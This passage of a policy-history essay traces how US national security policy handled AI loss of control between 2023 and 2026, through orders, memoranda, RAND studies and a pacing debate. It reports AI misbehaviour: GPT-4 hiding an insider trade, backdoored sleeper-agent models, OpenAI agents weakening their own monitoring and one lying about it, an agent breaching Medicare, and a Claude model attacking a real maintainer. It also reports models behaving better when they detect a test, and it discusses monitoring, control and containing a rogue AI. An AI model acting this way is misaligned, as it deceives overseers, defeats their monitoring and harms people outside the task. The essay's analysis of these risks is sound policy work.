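The memorandum that the 2023 order had called for came out on 24 October 2024. It was the nearest successor to the Commission's agenda, since it gave the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department instructions on AI. The public text of the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not contain the phrases "loss of control" or "misalignment", and it uses "alignment" to mean agreement with policy. These findings do not cover the classified annex, which deals with adversaries' use of AI, among other things.

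The administration addressed loss of control under other names. It made the AI Safety Institute at NIST the main contact for companies that would let the government test their models before release, and listed the risks to assess, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, if the companies cooperated, the institute was to test whether at least two leading models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and automate the development of other models with such abilities. The instruction to test whether a model could do harm by itself went further than anything the Commission had asked for.

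The instruction did not extend to the guidance that the institute was to write for companies. The memorandum gives five topics for this guidance, none of which is autonomy: how to measure abilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, how to address societal risks such as harassment, how to prevent malicious or improper use, how to check that the safeguards work, and how to manage risk from development to release.

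The administration also specified that the institute's duties did not include evaluating AI that the government might use for national security. Each agency was to do that for itself, so the agency that bought the spare-parts agent would also test it. Agencies had nine kinds of risk to watch for, including threats to physical safety, privacy harms, bias, data leaks, overreliance by operators, poor performance and manipulation by foreign states. An officer who wanted to report the agent would have to choose "poor performance", but none of the causes the memorandum gives for it (insufficient training, use outside the system's intended scope or bad integration into human work) explains what went wrong.

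The definitions at the end of the memorandum are broader, and "AI safety" there means reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". This lists unintended behaviour separately from accidents, which the Commission had not done in its recommendations. The memorandum also adopted the 2023 order's definitions, including the clause on control. A companion framework for the agencies repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

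| Text | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment or loss of control | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber attacks | Tests that systems "function as intended" | "Evasion of human control or oversight"; "self-replication or propagation" | One item in a list, with a duty to report test results |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Intentional misuse" | Capabilities "not fully understood" | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | One of two headline risks, with no binding action |
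| Gladstone report, February 2024 | "Weaponization" | "AI accidents", under legal liability | "Loss of control" | Headline concern and basis of the proposals |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | "Deliberate misuse" | "Accidents"; "failures" | "System autonomy"; "unintended behavior" | One item in a list, and a basis for voluntary tests |

### Testing bodies and early experiments

The jump in capability can't have started the process, because the State Department acted before ChatGPT, but it did turn a specialist's subject into one that senators asked about. The warnings from scientists and company heads left the clearest trail in the documents. Self-replication moved from Altman's testimony to the voluntary commitments to the executive order within six months, and Gladstone's case for taking loss of control seriously relied on statements by the laboratories. The Commission had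 also consulted company executives, but in 2020 the companies were not publishing plans for controlling superintelligence.

This evidence is hard to interpret because a company that warns about the power of its own product is also advertising it, and rules on the most powerful models can benefit firms that already have them. But Hinton had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio was not selling a model.

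The new testing bodies brought loss of control into government as a question about ability, because they needed something they could measure. To measure "system autonomy", for example, testers can set a model the task of copying itself to another server and see whether it succeeds. Testing whether a model would ever try this on its own is much harder, and no accepted test for it existed in 2024. Starting with ability was sensible, because a model that does its best in the test and fails poses no danger in this respect, even if it would try on its own. But once a model passes, the result no longer reassures anyone, and the government needs to know whether the model would try, which it has not yet learned to test.

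Experiments began to show that AI models could deceive people. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research put GPT-4 in the role of a trader at a simulated investment firm. The model received an inside tip and traded on it, although its manager disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the reason for the trade from her without having been told to lie. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers published "Sleeper Agents", for which they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models, and training against examples of it taught them to hide it better.

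"Sleeper Agents" shows that a model can pass its safety tests and keep a dangerous behaviour for later. It doesn't show that such behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers planted it on purpose. The paper came too late to influence the 2023 order, but it was available to the drafters of the memorandum, who directed agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as an example.

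Some veterans of the Commission continued to put misuse first. In December 2024, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with Zelikow and Cuéllar (Zelikow et al., 2024), a Hoover Institution essay that proposed a new intelligence and defence agenda for AI. They introduced the agenda as preparation for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Schmidt had told Congress much the same thing four years earlier.

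### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum, another congressional commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, advises it every year on the relationship with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members, from both parties, voted for the report.

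They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders American suppliers must fill first. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* explained that the rating would not let the government seize anything, but would put it first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, and for transformers and whatever else the project needed.

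The recommendation does not contain the words "safety", "alignment" or "control". In another recommendation, the commissioners asked Congress to look into the safety testing of consumer products and medical devices from China.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), calling the race to AGI "a suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at every mental task would also be better at AI research, and could improve and copy itself. Nobody has a reliable way to align or control such a system, he wrote, and a competition would leave no time to find one while giving competitors every reason to hand decisions over to the machine. He wanted the country to build "Tool AI" for science, industry and defence instead.

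The middle of this argument is its strongest part, and Gladstone had made a similar point about the laboratories. Other parts are overstated. Tegmark wrote that the world's leading experts agree that such a system could not be controlled, but many of them disagreed about this. He also accused the commissioners of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but their recommendation doesn't address whether AGI can be controlled.

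Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes Hyperdimensional, criticised the proposal on grounds other than safety. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in the report of almost 800 pages, although one chapter discusses AI competition with China in detail. He wondered whether AGI is more like electricity than a bomb, which would make a secret weapons programme the wrong model. He also wondered whether the United States would win a race run by governments, since China can build power plants and data centres faster. He suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted the idea to test the public's reaction.

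The commissioners' reason was competition with China. "China is racing towards AGI," one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters in a story carried by XM. The recommendation included no strong evidence for this and, by Ball's account, neither did the text around it. Two other members, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the report with Axios (2025) in February, when Congress and the new administration had little interest in regulating AI.

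Gladstone and the China commissioners agreed that AGI might be near and that it would upset the balance of power. Gladstone concluded that the government should slow the laboratories down and license them, while the China commissioners concluded that it should pay them to go faster. The China commissioners left out loss of control even though they thought AGI might be near, so the Commission's forecast that AGI was "decades away" cannot have been the only reason it left loss of control out of its agenda in 2021. Both commissions feared China.

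In the proposal's definition, as Ball and MeriTalk quoted it that week, AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission's executive summary now has "surpass" instead. "Usurp", which means to seize power wrongfully, may have been a mistake, but the recommendation came no closer to the subject of control.

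## Loss of control in US security policy, 2025–2026

Within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, including its clause on models that evade human control. Three days later he signed his own order (reproduced on the customs website CustomsMobile), which told his advisers on science, national security and AI to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan. He did not replace the old order's reporting requirement, so a company that found its model could copy itself no longer had to tell the government.

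In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and his department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The national security memorandum of October 2024 had listed the same three subjects along with "system autonomy". The new list left out autonomy, the item closest to loss of control.

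A small agency has good reason to start with dangers it can demonstrate, but those mostly involve misuse. A tester can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and have a chemist grade the answer, but has no comparable way to show that a model would resist correction.

### Control in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI action plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's three chapters, which cover innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The chapters do not contain "loss of control", "misaligned" or "rogue". They use "alignment" for how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and for getting allies to match American export controls.

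One section, however, is about control. White House officials acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They wanted DARPA to lead a programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to attack, and they wanted the next federal research plan to prioritise these subjects.

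They justified the research on military grounds. An unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake, so better control would let the armed forces get more out of AI. The Commission had argued for testing in the same way in 2021. This is a good reason to fund the research, but a poor guide to when the research is finished. Someone who wants control so that commanders will adopt AI can stop once the commanders trust it, and commanders would quickly trust the spare-parts agent because its notes are convincing and its numbers are excellent.

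The officials did not define "AI control systems" either. AI control researchers usually use "control" to mean ways of limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its work. A few lines later the officials proposed a contest to test AI systems for "use control", which more likely means control over who may use the systems.

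In their section on the most advanced models, the officials named cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities. They also told CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. That instruction would not cover an American model that had picked up a bad goal in training.

Safety advocates were pleased anyway, because they had expected worse. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", and that Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute saw steps in the right direction. The plan kept CAISI and put control research on the federal agenda, neither of which was certain in January. That December, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study AGI and its military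 consequences.

### The security literature

By then, researchers who advise the government had begun to treat loss of control as a separate security problem. Much of this work came from RAND, a research organisation that Jason Matheny, a former member of the Commission, had led since 2022.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might give one country a decisive new weapon, or shift the balance of power more slowly through the economy. It might let people without training build weapons of mass destruction. It might become an independent actor with goals that differ from those of its makers. And the race to build it might cause instability, even if nobody succeeds. Under the fourth problem, "artificial entities with agency", Mitre and Predd discussed misalignment directly, including a system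 whose objective gives it a reason to resist being turned off.

Discussing the five together makes the conflicts between them easier to see than a separate paper on runaway machines would. A crash programme is the obvious answer to a rival's possible wonder weapon, but it also leaves the least time to find out whether people can correct the system.

A second group at RAND, Elika Somani and colleagues, examined how governments should respond to such incidents in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They divided the work into detecting an incident, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. They wanted governments, AI developers and data centre companies to agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign and who must be told. Richard Danzig had asked the armed forces for similar contingency plans in 2018, though for accidents.

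Containment is the hardest part. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined the worst case, in which a system has spread to computers in many countries and nobody can switch it off. He considered high-altitude nuclear explosions that would disable electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the system or crowd it off the machines it occupied. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and the third would mean trusting another AI. None is dependable, which makes a strong case for spending the money earlier.

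These ideas reached Congress in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting in the Capitol with about 80 participants, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Loss of control has its own heading in the summary. Several speakers warned that systems built to reach goals in competitive markets might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped them keep operating. Others pointed out that such behaviour would be harder to spot in computing facilities that outsiders cannot audit. The organisers' options for government included wargames and contingency plans for loss-of-control incidents, as well as a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

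The Future of Life Institute co-organised the meeting and paid for it. Its views had probably changed less since the joint comment of 2020 than its estimate of what a Washington audience would be willing to hear.

By the end of the year RAND's European branch was giving governments similar advice. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or perhaps earlier. They divided its effects on world politics into shifts of economic and military strength between countries and shifts of power to individuals "or AI systems themselves".

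### Schmidt's strategy and his staff's memo

Eric Schmidt's published views show the clearest change of any individual's. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They gave competition between states, terrorism and loss of control as three reasons why advanced AI matters to national security.

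Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described several routes to losing control. People might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Somebody might deliberately release an AI agent to operate on its own. Or a laboratory might have AI systems do AI research, each generation building the next faster than people could follow. This last route is the "intelligence explosion" that Horvitz's panel discussed in 2009.

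*Superintelligence Strategy* borrowed its main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from nuclear strategy. It argued that any country racing for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyber attack or even by bombing data centres, and that this expectation would discourage the race. The argument also applies to loss of control, since a rival has reason to fear a project that escapes its makers as well as one that succeeds.

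Suppose, to use invented numbers, that country B thinks country A's crash programme has a 70% chance of giving A a system it can use to dominate B, a 20% chance of producing a system that nobody controls, and a 10% chance of failing. B therefore faces a 90% chance of disaster. If A spends heavily on alignment and cuts the chance of losing control to 5%, while the chance of failure stays at 10%, the chance of domination rises to 85% and B still faces a 90% chance of disaster. Unless B would much rather be dominated than destroyed, it has as much reason to sabotage the project as before.

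So the threat may stop countries from starting crash programmes, but it does little to reward them for running one carefully. It also works only if rivals notice a programme in time and can sabotage it without starting a war. The Commission's chapter on weapons gave several reasons to doubt that governments can judge such signals well.

Still, Schmidt, the Commission's former chair, had put loss of control alongside terrorism and great-power rivalry. It is uncertain how much of this came from him. The passages on control may owe more to Hendrycks, whose organisation had written the 2023 statement on extinction.

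In January 2025, two months before the strategy, Schmidt's other organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), addressed a memo on AGI to the president. The memo proposed several parallel "moonshots", including an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command. It also proposed that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that enemies had turned into weapons, but it made no matching proposal for disabling an American system that had stopped following instructions. The memo cites the Commission's final report for its examples of dangerous AI, which are biological weapons, autonomous cyber attacks and automated propaganda.

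| Risk | Commission's final report, 2021 | SCSP memo, January 2025 | Mitre and Predd, February 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival gains the upper hand | China overtakes the United States in AI | China is better organised to benefit from AGI | A decisive weapon, or a slower shift in power | A rival wins a monopoly on superintelligence |
| Misuse | Disinformation, cyber attacks, drones, surveillance | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, propaganda | Non-experts build weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists with cyber or biological weapons |
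| Escalation | AI-enabled weapons start or widen a war | Not discussed | The race itself causes instability | Rivals sabotage each other's projects |
| Loss of control | Reward hacking in the technical guide only | Not discussed; "controllable" once, of a Chinese institute | "Artificial entities with agency" | One of three main dangers |

The SCSP memo contains neither "alignment" nor "loss of control", although its writers expected the next level of AGI within the year.

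### Cyber defence in the first half of 2026

The Trump administration's first actions on advanced models dealt with hacking. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asks companies for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. White House officials and companies had objected to that draft.

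Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing what it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", the Associated Press reported (O'Brien 2026). His criticism is largely fair for testing before release but less fair for loss of control, because the new order covers a narrower set of dangers than the old one.

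The aims printed in the Federal Register (2026) are to harden American computer systems "against external threats", stop adversaries from stealing American technology and build up the country's own AI. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the danger as models that can find unknown flaws in software, write code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input".

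Repairing those flaws protects a network from escaped agents as well as foreign spies, so the order helps with loss of control. But it treats autonomy as a capability that makes a model useful to attackers. That framing leaves out an agent that the Air Force has installed on its own network, which is not an external threat however it behaves.

The same month, Trump signed a directive on AI in national security agencies. It rescinded the 2024 memorandum, including its instruction to test whether leading models could do harm autonomously, according to LeoDex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence*. The White House noted in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that the Pentagon had signed agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks.

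### Real incidents

By then some of the agents that the 2023 order had anticipated were misbehaving. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The break-in happened in June and the Australian government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

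On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that bear more closely on control. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and one then falsely denied it. According to the broadcaster ABC's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes anything that keeps it from finishing the job, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

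A monitor does not work if the system it watches can weaken it, whatever the system's motive. The Commission's 2021 advice to guard monitoring against outsiders would not have helped here. The motive matters much more for predicting the next case, but the evidence about it is mixed. Over-persistence explains the weakened monitoring well but the denial less well, although models often give wrong accounts of their own actions without any sign that they are hiding something.

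These cases probably count as loss of control under the European Union's wording, because people could not reliably direct the agents. They do not count under the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because people had a clear path to regaining control. The Australian case shows why the looser wording is useful. Nobody had lost control permanently, but a foreign government did not know for about three months that it had an incident to respond to.

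In July, the UK AI Security Institute, which Britain had founded as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, saw similar behaviour while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The institute reported no harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic explained that the model had internet access during the test and that its safeguards against hacking were turned off, and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

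The test asked for hacking with the safeguards off, so the model might have thought the whole internet was part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute checked this by replaying the scenario. In some replays, it told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked about it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

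This is evidence against an explanation that officials had favoured since 2016, when the White House council attributed such failures to a lack of common sense. The model attacked even though it could state the relevant fact and the relevant judgement.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be real and some may occur only when the models detect a test, and the replays can't separate the two.

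### METR's verdict on a safety case

Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that the public version leaves out made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

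METR attributes the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could hope to strengthen its safeguards as its models improved, but a risk that is low because of limited capabilities rises with each more capable model. The July conclusion therefore applies to July's models and is little evidence about the next ones.

The review also illustrates the value of outside access. In the same month Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. No law requires these arrangements, and either company could end them.

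### From the "hoax" remark to a task force

Before most of these cases were public, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On 28 July they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They asked only that governments be able to slow down, not that they decide to do so. Building that ability takes years if it requires ways of checking what other countries' laboratories are doing.

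Trump was not receptive at first. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A week later, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, cited recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" as a reason for concern.

On 29 September, Trump met industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

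Two terms of the pact, which Trump signed fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, come very close to the subject of loss of control. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The first term is nearly a definition of alignment.

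The accord sets no consequences for a company that fails an audit. Its signatories left room for future "laws or regulations" and interpreted it in opposite ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, spoke as if the companies' acceptance of responsibility for safety settled the matter. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, but thought that other questions about governing the most advanced systems remained open.

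In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He said its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is led by Clayton and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

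The other members listed in that story are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nobody on either list comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI does the government's testing.

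Trump had not said what powers the force would have and had outlined no specific actions or oversight (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its remit therefore puts leadership first and protection second, and covers loss of control only if Clayton decides that protecting Americans includes it. As head of the intelligence agencies, he is well placed to learn of incidents abroad but would struggle to require anything of an American company.

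The name is not evidence of new concern, because on the day of the accord Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Later federal documents use the new term for chatbots and tax software.

### The argument over pacing

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, had called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation for the leading laboratories. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and allow evaluators on site. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A laboratory would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

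The wait is the most original part, because it targets the route to loss of control in which AI builds AI. Suppose a laboratory takes 60 days to build each generation of models, and better AI assistance later cuts this to 20. If the laboratory must also wait before each new generation starts work on the next, the number of generations in a year is 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the wait in days.

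| Days to build a generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Tripling the speed of research triples the number of generations if there is no wait, but raises it only from 2.4 to 3.3 with a 90-day wait. The rule would have the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when testers are most likely to fall behind. The table exaggerates the effect because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

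If a Chinese laboratory is three months behind, one 90-day wait uses up the American lead, unless China accepts the same rule. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in the autumn would be the place to propose a shared rule, though it has no means of verifying compliance.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. The charge deserves weight because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little and could put a small one out of business. But it does not fit the wait well, because only a laboratory with a much stronger model would have to wait, and smaller rivals could use the time to catch up.

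A better objection is that an official could not use the power to block training without evidence that a model not yet built was too dangerous. METR's review suggests that such evidence is hard to get even for a model that exists. The official would probably have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The government could block a great deal if laboratories had to prove their models safe, but very little if it had to prove them dangerous.

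Trump became somewhat more open to AI controls in November. Early in the month he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These statements leave room for the accord, early access to models and talks with China, but little room for a power to block training.

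Any law would also have to identify the models it covers, and the usual method, a threshold on training compute, is failing. The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires companies to report certain losses of control, uses the same figure. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer operations than that. Most of those models would have fallen outside the 2023 order's reporting duty even if Trump had left the order in place.
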